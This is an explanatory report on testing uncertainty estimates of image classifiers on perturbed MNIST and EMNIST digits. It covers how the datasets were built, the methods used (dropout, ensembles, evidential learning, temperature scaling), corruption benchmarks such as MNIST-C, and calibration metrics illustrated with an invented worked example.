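# Testing uncertainty estimates on perturbed MNIST and EMNIST images: the benchmarks, the metrics and their limits

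## The datasets and what a classifier reports about its own uncertainty

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers attach a number to each answer, and users would like to treat that number as a degree of certainty that is high when they can rely on the answer and low when a person should check it. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that produces such numbers and tests whether users can trust them. Tests on handwriting are among the most common and easiest to run. Researchers train a classifier on clean images of digits or letters, then give it images that are rotated, noisy, ambiguous or of something else entirely, and see how the numbers change.

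The test is still in regular use. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, reports uncertainty on noisy digits, digits rotated by up to 360 degrees, and pictures of clothing. Researchers disagree about what a good uncertainty score should do with such images. Some want it to match accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Others want it to identify errors, to rise on inputs unlike the training data, or to distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. A method may meet one of these demands and fail another.

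### MNIST

MNIST is a set of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Its digits come from a larger collection of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had offered the handwriting of 2,000 Census Bureau employees as training data and that of 500 high-school students as test data, and the students' digits were much harder to recognise. As Yadav and Bottou recount in *Cold Case* (2019), Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they mixed the two groups. They put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, and filled each set up to 60,000 with census digits. They then cut the test set to 10,000, perhaps because the computers of 1994 were slow.

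They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed the box in a 28 by 28 frame so that the digit's centre of gravity, the average position of its ink, fell in the middle. The exact code is lost, but Yadav and Bottou reconstructed it by trial and error, and in doing so traced each image back to its writer.

Yadav and Bottou found that the first 5,001 test images come from students and the remaining 4,999 from only 48 census employees, whose very clean digits add little to the total error. Their version of LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network, got 0.82% of the test images wrong, or about 82 digits. Any statistic about the mistakes of a good MNIST classifier therefore rests on a few dozen images, most of them in students' handwriting. Researchers perturb the test images partly to get more mistakes to study.

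The reconstruction also revealed a rounding error that leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. Image preparation can therefore cause distribution shift, and may contribute to it when a study trains on one handwriting set and tests on another.

### EMNIST

Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, extended the format to letters. Their source is NIST Special Database 19, which holds 814,255 handwritten digits, capitals and lowercase letters as black-and-white scans of 128 by 128 pixels. The conversion of each scan has five steps:

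1. A Gaussian filter with a width (σ) of 1 blurs the scan and softens the edges of the strokes.
2. The program finds the smallest rectangle that contains the character and crops the scan to it.
3. It centres this rectangle in a square whose side equals the rectangle's longer dimension, so that the character keeps its proportions.
4. It pads the square with an empty border of 2 pixels.
5. It shrinks the result to 28 by 28 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a smooth blend of its neighbours, and stretches the grey values to the range from 0 to 255.

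MNIST scales each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and places the digit's centre of mass at the centre of the image. EMNIST centres each character by its bounding box and scales it to fill as much of the frame as possible. The images look similar and load the same way, but EMNIST's characters are larger. Cohen and colleagues ran identical networks on both datasets and found the EMNIST digits easier to classify at every network size. They attribute most of the difference to the better use of the frame. For letters, the enlargement also removes differences in relative size that help a reader tell a capital from a lowercase letter.

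The split into training and test data also differs. In MNIST, no student's handwriting appears in both sets. Cohen and colleagues describe a new random draw from the pooled characters, which can put the same person's handwriting in both sets unless the characters are split by writer.

EMNIST has six splits. ByClass keeps all 62 classes separate. ByMerge combines the capital and lowercase forms of fifteen letters that look alike in both cases, such as C, O and S, which leaves 47 classes. The other four splits are smaller, and each contains the same number of images per class.

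| Split | Classes | Training images | Test images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByClass | 62 | 697,932 | 116,323 | 814,255 |
| ByMerge | 47 | 697,932 | 116,323 | 814,255 |
| Balanced | 47 | 112,800 | 18,800 | 131,600 |
| Letters (as released) | 26 | 124,800 | 20,800 | 145,600 |
| Digits | 10 | 240,000 | 40,000 | 280,000 |
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |

Published figures for the Letters split disagree. The table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists 37 classes and 103,600 images, but the text describes a task with 26 classes, one for each letter of the alphabet. NIST's page for the dataset and the readme by Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, *The EMNIST Dataset*, both give 26 classes and 145,600 images. The table's figures seem to come from the letter portion of the Balanced split, in which 37 of the 47 classes are letters. With 2,800 images per class, those 37 classes contain 103,600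 images.

The error has spread to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. The catalogue lists Letters with 37 classes, 88,800 training images and 14,800 test images. However, *An MLP Baseline for Handwriting Recognition Using Planar Curvature and Gradient Orientation* (2025) reports 145,600 Letters images loaded through TensorFlow. Nouri (2026), in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, used the same total, with 124,800 training and 20,800 test images in 26 classes. The released data therefore have 26 classes, not 37.

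Letters are harder to classify than digits. Nouri's baseline convolutional network classified 95.63% of the Letters test images correctly and made 908 errors. More than half of these errors came from two pairs of letters, with 344 confusions between I and L and 137 between G and Q. Nine years earlier, Cohen and colleagues had found that a much simpler network also confused these two pairs most often.

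### Softmax, confidence and entropy

For each image, a classifier with *K* classes first computes *K* raw scores, called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, its softmax output is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest output, and its confidence is the value of that output. On a digit task, confidence ranges from 0.1, when all ten classes tie, to 1.

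Confidence ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed. Predictive entropy takes it into account:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln *K*, when all *K* classes are equally likely. Suppose a classifier gives an image a 60% probability of being a 4. If the other 40% all goes to 9, the entropy is 0.67. If it is spread evenly over the nine remaining digits, the entropy is 1.55. Confidence is 0.6 in both cases. Because the maximum depends on the number of classes (2.30 for ten digits, 3.26 for 26 letters), raw entropies from MNIST and EMNIST Letters can't be compared directly.

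Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. The exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in the outputs. With two classes, a logit lead of 3 gives a confidence of about 0.95. The outputs must also add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a small fully connected MNIST classifier with an error rate of 1.69% had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on images of pure Gaussian noise. Correct answers still tended to have higher confidence than errors or out-of-distribution images, so confidence may be useful for ranking predictions even when it is worthless as a probability. Ordinary networks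 can still be badly overconfident a decade later. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes a standard convolutional network that classified a rotated 1 as a 2 with 100% confidence.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. A hastily written digit may look halfway between a 4 and a 9, and more training data will not settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A network trained only on upright digits has no basis for judging a tilted one until it is trained on tilted examples. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists noisy sensors and disagreement among labelers as typical aleatoric sources, and small training sets, rare classes and gaps in the training data's coverage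 as epistemic ones.

Many writers make a capital I and a lowercase l with the same vertical stroke. Nouri tried to reduce confusion between similar letters with a training objective that pushed the most often confused pairs further apart in the network's internal representation. Errors between I and L fell only from 344 to 334, and errors between G and Q rose from 137 to 145. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the remaining uncertainty lies in the images, though a failed remedy does not prove it. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric also depends on what information one treats as fixed. The uncertainty between I and L is irreducible only for someone who has just the 28 by 28 image. On the original form, the size of the stroke relative to its neighbours might well show which letter it is.

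A single softmax output does not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. If a network splits its probability 50–50 between 4 and 9, the digit may be ambiguous or the network may have learned too little. Confidence and predictive entropy are the same in both cases.

### Five ways to estimate or correct uncertainty

Five methods recur throughout the experiments on handwritten characters.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps doing this after training and passes the same image through the network many times. The average of the predictions gives the final class probabilities, and users treat the spread among the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

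A deep ensemble is a set of networks, typically five, that share an architecture and a training set but start from different random weights. Training leads each network to a somewhat different solution, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their softmax outputs.

Stochastic variational inference (SVI) replaces a network's fixed weights with probability distributions, commonly a Gaussian for each weight. Training fits these distributions to the data while keeping them close to a distribution the designer chose in advance. To classify an image, the program draws several sets of weights from the learned distributions, computes a prediction with each set and averages the predictions.

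Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, instead of a single set of probabilities. It treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence for each class. When the total evidence is small, the distribution is wide, which indicates epistemic uncertainty after one pass through the network.

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's logits by one constant, the temperature, without changing the network. The user fits the temperature on held-out data to correct the confidence. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the order of the classes stays the same, so the answers and the accuracy don't change.

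In the two-class example with a logit lead of 3, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.82. Temperature scaling needs images that the network did not train on. In each of the four smaller EMNIST splits, the last part of the training set can serve as a ready-made validation set of the same size as the test set.

The methods differ a good deal in how much computation they need and how many values they have to learn. An ensemble of five requires training and running five networks. MC dropout needs one trained network but many passes for each image. SVI with Gaussian weights doubles the number of values to learn, because every weight has a mean and a variance, and Valdenegro-Toro warns that training can break down in large networks. EDL needs one network and one pass, and temperature scaling adds a single parameter to a trained network.

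Having several predictions to average also provides information that a single softmax output lacks. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives an image a 90% probability of being a 4 and a 10% probability of being a 9, while another member gives the reverse. The average is 50–50, the same as if both members had divided the probability evenly, but the members disagree only in the first case. Disagreement points to epistemic uncertainty, while members that all divide the probability evenly point to an ambiguous image.

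How well the disagreement tracks a real lack of knowledge depends on the method. Valdenegro-Toro tested several methods on toy problems with increasing amounts of training data, which should reduce epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty clearly shrank for ensembles. For MC dropout, it shrank when the task was to separate two groups of points but hardly changed when the task was to fit a noisy sine curve.

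### Images that keep their label and images that never had one

A perturbed input is a test image altered by noise, blur, rotation or a similar change that is meant to leave its true label the same. For example, a 3 tilted by fifteen degrees is still a 3. MNIST-C is a ready-made test set of such corrupted digits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes in the training data. A picture of a boot is OOD for a digit classifier, so any digit the classifier picks is wrong.

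A perturbed digit still has a correct label, so an experimenter can measure accuracy on it, and a classifier that recognises a tilted 3 can justifiably report high confidence. An image of a boot has no correct label among the digits, so the experimenter can only check whether the classifier's uncertainty is higher than on ordinary digits. A test that required high uncertainty on every altered image would penalise the classifier that handles the alterations best.

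Many authors also use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for inputs that belong to a known class but look unlike the training data. Valdenegro-Toro applies it to dogs and cats that look very unlike those in the training set, as well as to foxes and houses. *Epistemic Deep Learning* applies it to noisy and rotated MNIST digits. To distinguish unusual members of a known class from inputs with no valid class, this report uses OOD only for the latter unless otherwise noted.

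The boundary can also move with the strength of the alteration. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so the original label is wrong for any reader who does not know about the rotation. Both *Epistemic Deep Learning* and *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* use rotations from 0 to 360 degrees, which include this case. Heavy noise can erase a digit altogether. In the second paper, accuracy falls from 99.25% on clean test digits to 9.74% on noisy ones, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Yet the method's uncertainty score rises only from 0.33 to 0.53, against 19.19 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The paper counts this as successful detection of both noisy and OOD data, which is fair for the clothing but generous for the noisy digits, since their score stays close to the clean level while nearly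 every answer is wrong. The paper also gives an accuracy of 6.78% on the clothing images, but this figure does not measure digit recognition because those images contain no digits.

Some images fit neither description. Letters shown to a digit classifier should be OOD, but a handwritten O can look identical to a 0. Other images may have two plausible labels. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), a study of SVI networks, tests aleatoric uncertainty with artificial digits that each resemble two classes, and epistemic uncertainty with Fashion-MNIST.

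### Ten invented predictions

The ten predictions below are invented to show how the uncertainty metrics work on an example small enough to calculate by hand. Five are for clean digits and five are for digits rotated too little to change their labels.

| Prediction (invented) | Image | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.99 | correct |
| 2 | clean | 0.98 | correct |
| 3 | clean | 0.97 | correct |
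| 4 | clean | 0.95 | correct |
| 5 | clean | 0.89 | correct |
| 6 | rotated | 0.96 | wrong |
| 7 | rotated | 0.85 | correct |
| 8 | rotated | 0.68 | wrong |
| 9 | rotated | 0.58 | correct |
| 10 | rotated | 0.45 | wrong |

The classifier gets all five clean digits right and two of the five rotated ones, an accuracy of 70%. Its confidence is mostly lower on the rotated digits, as it should be. However, prediction 6 is wrong and has higher confidence than two of the correct predictions on clean digits. Prediction 9 is correct, but its confidence was low enough that a cautious user would probably have discarded it.

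## How the test images are perturbed or replaced

The most direct way to test a digit classifier's uncertainty is to change the test images by known, increasing amounts. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of uncertainty methods, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) rotated MNIST digits or shifted them sideways, and recorded the accuracy and predicted probabilities at each step. They also tested the same networks on notMNIST images of letters, which have no correct digit label, so they recorded only the predictions. They wanted uncertainty to rise as accuracy fell on the altered digits, and to be high on the letters.

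### Rotation, translation and noise

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) reanalysed those predictions in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* and listed the steps. The rotations go from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. The translations go up to 14 pixels in steps of 2, and they "roll" the image, so pixel columns that leave on the right come back on the left. Fourteen pixels, half the width of the frame, is the largest possible shift, because a roll of 16 pixels to the right gives the same image as a roll of 12 to the left. An MNIST digit usually has a margin of about 4 pixels or more on each side, so the first two steps mostly move the digit without breaking it. With larger shifts, strokes begin to reappear at the opposite edge.

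Other studies use different ranges of angles. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) uses random angles between 30 and 45 degrees, so the digits look unlike the training images but many stay recognisable. *Epistemic Deep Learning* divides the full circle into six bands of 60 degrees and draws a random angle within each. In the affNIST dataset, hosted by the University of Toronto, each digit is on a larger, 40 by 40 pixel canvas and is slanted and rotated by at most 20 degrees either way. The files record the exact transformation of every image, so a tester can plot uncertainty against the angle without making new images. The tests behind "accuracy on rotated MNIST" therefore range from easy to nearly impossible.

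The strength of Gaussian noise is usually given as the standard deviation of the random values added to the pixels, which means little without the pixel scale. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, then clips the result to that range. Most of a digit image is black, and clipping removes the negative values there, which are about half of the noise. *Addressing Deep Learning Model Calibration Using Evidential Neural Networks and Uncertainty-Aware Training* (Dawood, Chan and colleagues, 2023) first rescales the images to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on the 0–1 scale, so a noise level of 0.5 on the rescaled images is equivalent to about 0.15 on the 0–1 scale.

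Noise can also change the average brightness. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added noise of constant spread to Fashion-MNIST images and raised the noise's mean from 0 to 0.5, which made the images steadily brighter. They call the shifted images out-of-distribution. In this report's terms, they are perturbed inputs, because each image still belongs to its original class.

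Whether a method looks good can depend on whether the user needs it to classify changed images correctly or to detect that they have changed. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* applies three changes to the same 2,000 MNIST test images: a shift of 3 pixels to the right, the clipped noise, and a 6 by 6 pixel patch that hides the centre. Under noise, an evidential method called CDEC classified only 47.92% of the digits correctly, compared with 90.30% for a rival. But CDEC gave a noisy digit a higher epistemic uncertainty score than a clean one about 93% of the time.

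### When the change destroys the label

Accuracy on a perturbed image is meaningful only if the original label is still correct. Rotating an image by 180 degrees makes a 6 look like a 9 and a 9 look like a 6, and these two digits make up about a fifth of the MNIST test set. If a classifier reads every rotated 6 and 9 as a person would, its accuracy against the original labels can be no higher than about 80%.

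The old labels distort uncertainty scores too. Suppose a classifier gives an upside-down 6 a 99% probability of being a 9 and a 1% probability of being a 6, which is a sensible reading of the image. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the old label over the ten classes, is 0.196 (lower is better). A classifier that gives every digit a 10% probability, whatever the image, gets a better score of 0.09. At large angles, part of the advantage of a generally unconfident method may therefore come from wrong labels.

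Other digits, such as 0 and 8, look much the same upside down. Kompa and colleagues measured how often the correct label was in the smallest set of classes that together had at least 95% of the probability. This share fell as the rotation increased but rose again after about 120 degrees, which they attribute to such symmetric digits. At 180 degrees, some digits return to a familiar shape, some turn into other digits, and some, such as 4 and 7, no longer look like any digit, so this rotation is not simply a harder version of a 90-degree one.

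Rolling the image by 14 pixels splits the digit down the middle and swaps its halves, leaving them at opposite edges of the frame. The right half of an 8, now at the left edge, looks rather like a 3. High uncertainty is reasonable for such an image, but any score based on accuracy still treats 8 as the only correct answer.

Rolling loses no information and rotation loses very little, so someone who knows how the image was changed can undo the change and read the digit. Heavy noise or a large patch can permanently remove the strokes. In both cases, the original label is a poor standard for a classifier that receives only the altered image. A tester can limit rotation to angles at which people still read the digits correctly, or can report only the predictions for more extreme images, as Ovadia and colleagues' study does for letters.

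### Noise in the test images only, or in the training images too

In most of these tests, the network trains on clean images and only the test images are altered. The results show whether the network becomes less confident when its input changes in a way it did not see in training. Dawood and colleagues added the same level of noise to the training and test digits, which tests whether a network can learn how hard noisy digits are to read.

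Their LeNet-5 network got 98.9% of the digits right without noise and 98.3% at a noise level of 0.5. At their highest level, 6, the noise was nearly twice as large as the whole range from black to white, and accuracy fell to 62.5%. But the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was only 0.01, because training on many such images had matched its confidence to how often it identified the digit correctly. More images with the same noise would not restore the missing strokes, so most of this uncertainty is probably aleatoric.

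CDEC trained without noise and got fewer than half of the digits right at a noise level of about 0.65 in Dawood and colleagues' units. The two results aren't directly comparable because the networks and the clipping differ, but they show why a good score on noise included in the training data is weak evidence of how a network will handle unexpected noise.

Training with noise can also change how strongly a network responds to a later shift. Yeh and Yang trained Fashion-MNIST networks with four strengths of noise and measured robustness by how often their statistical test flagged brighter images. They concluded that mild noise made the network more robust, while strong noise could make it less so.

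### n-MNIST and MNIST-C

Results are hard to compare when researchers each make their own noisy digits, so some have published fixed sets. Basu, Karki and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Sparse Feature Representations using Probabilistic Quadtrees and Deep Belief Nets*, released n-MNIST, a set of three altered copies of MNIST: one with Gaussian noise, one with motion blur, and one with both Gaussian noise and reduced contrast. According to LSU's *The n-MNIST handwritten digit dataset*, the files contain 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the Gaussian noise in the first copy has a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.5.

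Basu and colleagues wanted to improve the recognition of noisy digits, not to measure uncertainty. They compared ten sizes of deep belief network, an older type of neural network. Error rates ranged from 1.86% to 4.64% on clean digits, from 3.50% to 5.64% on blurred digits, and from 32% to 91% on digits with Gaussian noise alone. The error rate on the digits with Gaussian noise did not rise or fall steadily with network size. Basu and colleagues' own method reduced it to between 10% and 13.5%.

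Liu and Wang (2024) later used n-MNIST to illustrate uncertainty estimates in *Implicit Generative Prior for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They show four motion-blurred digits for which their Bayesian network gives a range of probabilities for each class. The ranges are narrow for some digits and wide and overlapping for others, while an ordinary network assigns high probabilities to wrong classes for a 2 and a 4. These examples illustrate the method, but four images are too few to measure how well it performs. n-MNIST also includes altered training images, so results on it are hard to interpret unless researchers report which images they used to train the network.

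Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, built a set specifically to test networks on changes they had not trained on. They started with 31 corruptions from earlier research, such as noise, blur, distortions and lines drawn over the digit, and kept 15. Four principles guided the choice:

- Non-triviality: the corruption should lower the accuracy of various models.
- Semantic invariance: a person should still see the same digit.
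- Realism: a model could plausibly meet the change in use, through the camera, the surroundings or marks on the object.
- Breadth: the corruptions should cover many kinds of failure, without several that look alike or cause similar drops in accuracy.

Each corruption has a single severity, which Mu and Gilmer adjusted until it exposed weaknesses in modern convolutional networks but left the digit readable. They checked readability by looking at the images, and judged that most of a simple network's errors were on digits that people can easily classify. They did not report any measurements of human accuracy.

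The table lists the 15 corruptions from hardest to easiest for this simple convolutional network. The third column gives the network's accuracy after training on clean digits only, and the last column after further training on the other 30 corruptions.

| Corruption | What it does | Clean training | Training on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | moves the digit off centre | 56.33% | 87.39% |
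| Canny edges | replaces the strokes with their outlines | 67.17% | 73.98% |
| Stripe | inverts a vertical stripe in the centre | 91.47% | 75.36% |
| Fog | adds haze | 91.68% | 96.57% |
| Zigzag | draws bright zigzags over the digit | 91.79% | 96.13% |
| Motion blur | smears the image along a line | 93.67% | 94.71% |
| Rotate | turns the digit | 93.73% | 94.33% |
| Glass blur | shuffles nearby pixels, like frosted glass | 94.01% | 96.14% |
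| Impulse noise | sets random pixels to black or white | 95.20% | 95.79% |
| Scale | changes the digit's size | 96.01% | 85.40% |
| Brightness | brightens the image | 97.32% | 94.99% |
| Shear | slants the digit | 97.68% | 96.87% |
| Spatter | covers small areas with splotches | 97.76% | 97.74% |
| Dotted line | draws dotted lines over the digit | 98.09% | 98.81% |
| Shot noise | adds random noise like a camera sensor's | 98.26% | 98.06% |

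The network classified 99.22% of clean digits correctly. Mu and Gilmer give its average on the benchmark as 91.21%, but this figure includes the clean test set as a sixteenth entry. The average over the 15 corruptions alone is 90.68%, or about 930 errors per 10,000 images, compared with 78 on the clean set.

More than half of these errors come from translation and Canny edges. Without these two corruptions, the average accuracy is 95.13%. An overall score on MNIST-C therefore depends heavily on how a network handles off-centre digits and digits reduced to outlines. Training on MNIST doesn't prepare a network for off-centre digits, because the digits in MNIST are centred. Outlines also fit the principle of realism less well than fog or blur, since cameras and writers rarely produce them by accident.

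Mu and Gilmer also tested whether ordinary data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) would solve the benchmark. They trained the network on all but one of the 31 corruptions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, but some individual changes were much larger. Accuracy rose by 31 points on translated digits, perhaps because some of the other distortions also move strokes around, but fell by 16 points on the stripe and by almost 11 on rescaled digits.

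When the network was instead trained on the corruption it was tested on, it got at least 98.58% right on each of the 15. Training on all 31 together gave an average of 98.0%. Mu and Gilmer conclude that the benchmark loses its meaning when a model trains on its corruptions, because the test no longer measures how the model handles an unfamiliar change. The same applies to tests of uncertainty, since a network's confidence about foggy digits may be justified if it has trained on them, but doesn't show how it would react to a change it had never seen.

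The mistake is easy to make because TensorFlow's *mnist corrupted*, the catalogue entry for MNIST-C, lists 60,000 training images alongside the 10,000 test images. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) trains a system on clean, blurred and translated 3s, then tests whether the system can tell 3s from 8s when both have stripes, Canny edges or extra brightness. The test corruptions differ from the training ones, as Mu and Gilmer require, but the results aren't comparable with those of a system trained only on clean digits.

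Some studies ignore the digit labels and use MNIST-C to test whether corrupted images can be detected. *GEM-FI* (2026), a paper on evidential networks, measures how well an uncertainty score separates clean digits from corrupted ones. This penalises networks that remain accurate on the milder corruptions, such as shot noise, where Mu and Gilmer's simple network still classified 98% of the digits correctly.

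### Different test sets with the same name

Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, reports results on an "MNIST-C" that differs from Mu and Gilmer's. Zhang applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, a benchmark made for colour photographs, to the MNIST test set at five severities each, which gives 75 corrupted test sets. The two collections share only six corruptions: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness. Eight of Zhang's other nine, including snow, frost and JPEG compression, are candidates that Mu and Gilmer considered and left out. Zhang's version lacks translation and Canny edges, the two corruptions that cause most of the errors on the original.

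Both papers also use relative mean corruption error, which divides the rise in a classifier's error by the rise for a reference network. Mu and Gilmer's reference is their simple convolutional network, while Zhang's is AlexNet, which is older and larger. Zhang's method scores 34.1%, the best in the paper, although it misclassifies 11.7% of clean digits. The 34.1% isn't directly comparable with Mu and Gilmer's scores because the two papers use different images and reference networks.

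Two papers on uncertainty in small devices describe MNIST-C in ways that don't match Mu and Gilmer's set. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) gives it five severity levels and leaves out only snow, as "not defined", but the original has no severity levels and also lacks frost, contrast and JPEG compression. *TCUQ* (2025) cites Mu and Gilmer but describes the corruptions as noise, blur, weather and digital changes, which are the four families of ImageNet-C. n-MNIST is also easy to confuse with Li's *NMNIST (random noise and impulse noise)* (2025), in which randomly chosen pixels take random values or turn fully black or white, with no blur or change of contrast.

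### Replacing the digits with something else

Researchers test models on unfamiliar inputs by replacing the digits with images from another dataset. Ovadia and colleagues used notMNIST, whose letters come from printed typefaces rather than handwriting. rbalestr-lab's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.not_mnist* credits Yaroslav Bulatov with extracting the letters A to J from publicly available fonts. A version on Hugging Face matches MNIST in size and format, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels.

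| Substitute | What the images contain | Could a digit label be right? |
|---|---|---|
| notMNIST | printed letters from A to J | rarely, though an I can look like a 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | no |
| KMNIST | ten cursive Japanese characters | only by chance resemblance |
| Omniglot | handwritten characters from 50 alphabets | for some simple shapes |
| EMNIST Letters | handwritten Latin letters | often by appearance, as with O and 0 |
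| Textures (DTD) | photographs of surfaces and patterns | no |
| Pure noise | random pixel values | no |
| SVHN | photographs of house numbers | yes |

The difficulty of the test depends on which images replace the MNIST digits. Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021), in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles trained on MNIST on Fashion-MNIST, Omniglot, textures and three sets of 25,000 noise images each. The pixel values are Gaussian in one noise set, uniform in another, and either on or off in the third. They used a small network with eight layers because deeper ones already had nearly perfect scores and so couldn't show which method was best.

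A method may also pass for reasons that have little to do with shape. On the 0–1 scale, the average pixel is about 0.13 in MNIST and 0.29 in Fashion-MNIST, because clothes fill more of the frame than pen strokes. A program that measured only brightness could tell many of the images apart. KMNIST, which *GEM-FI* uses alongside Fashion-MNIST, consists of strokes on a black background and resembles the digits more closely.

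EMNIST letters are even closer to MNIST, but some look identical to digits, and a network may give other letters high uncertainty only because EMNIST's characters are larger in the frame. Testing the network on EMNIST's own digits can check for this. If they get the same high uncertainty as the letters, the format is probably the cause.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), networks read a mosaic of four MNIST digits as one number, and the test replaces one digit with an EMNIST letter. This is harder than a test that replaces the whole image, because the other three tiles are still valid digits. In one set of results, the chance that an altered mosaic had higher uncertainty than an ordinary one ranged from 71% to 90%, depending on the uncertainty measure. The ambiguous digits and clothing images in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* are part of Dirty-MNIST,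 a mixture that also includes ordinary digits.

SVHN's photographs of house numbers show the digits 0 to 9, so each has a valid label. By Ovadia and colleagues' definition, they are therefore shifted inputs, not out-of-distribution ones. Yeh and Yang converted the photographs to grey images of 28 by 28 pixels and gave them to a network trained on MNIST. Their test, which compares whole sets of images, correctly detected a difference between the two sets. But a test that treated SVHN as out-of-distribution would penalize a network for reading a digit correctly and confidently.

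## The view that confidence should match accuracy

Suppose a post office uses a classifier to read handwritten postcodes. A misread digit costs 100 cents, and a clerk's check costs 10. The cheapest rule is to accept an answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 10%, so the post office accepts every answer with confidence above 90%. It expects answers with 95% confidence to cost 5 cents each on average. If only 60% of those answers are right when the digits are tilted, they cost 40 cents each on average, and a clerk should have checked all of them.

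The practical argument for calibration, the requirement that confidence match accuracy, is that a post office using a network to read mail needs to know whether an answer is safe enough to accept. A score that only ranks answers from safer to riskier doesn't provide this. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the average confidence of modern networks is often well above their accuracy. Calibration matters even more on perturbed images. Nobody has the correct labels for tomorrow's mail, so a fall in accuracy stays hidden unless confidence falls with it. Ovadia and colleagues therefore wanted a network that is well calibrated on clean data to remain so as the data shift.

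Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. In the invented table of ten predictions, the average confidence is 0.83 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.13. On the five clean digits it is slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.956 and no errors. On the five rotated digits it is overconfident by 0.304. A user who receives mostly rotated digits would learn little from the overall figure.

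### Expected calibration error

A network rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice, so a tester has to group predictions with similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the range from 0 to 1 into *M* bins, usually of equal width. In each bin, it compares the share of correct answers, acc(*m*), with the average confidence, conf(*m*). It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the *N* predictions:

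$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(m) - \mathrm{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

A reliability diagram plots the same accuracies against confidence, and a perfectly calibrated network's plot follows the diagonal. Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between accuracy and confidence in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters most.

The table below computes ECE for the ten invented predictions, first with five bins and then with ten. It leaves out empty bins.

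| Number of bins | Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4–0.6 | 9, 10 | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.6–0.8 | 8 | 0.680 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.8–1.0 | 1–7 | 0.941 | 0.857 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.4–0.5 | 10 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.5–0.6 | 9 | 0.580 | 1 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.6–0.7 | 8 | 0.680 | 0 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.8–0.9 | 5, 7 | 0.870 | 1 | 0.026 |
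| 10 | 0.9–1.0 | 1–4, 6 | 0.970 | 0.800 | 0.085 |

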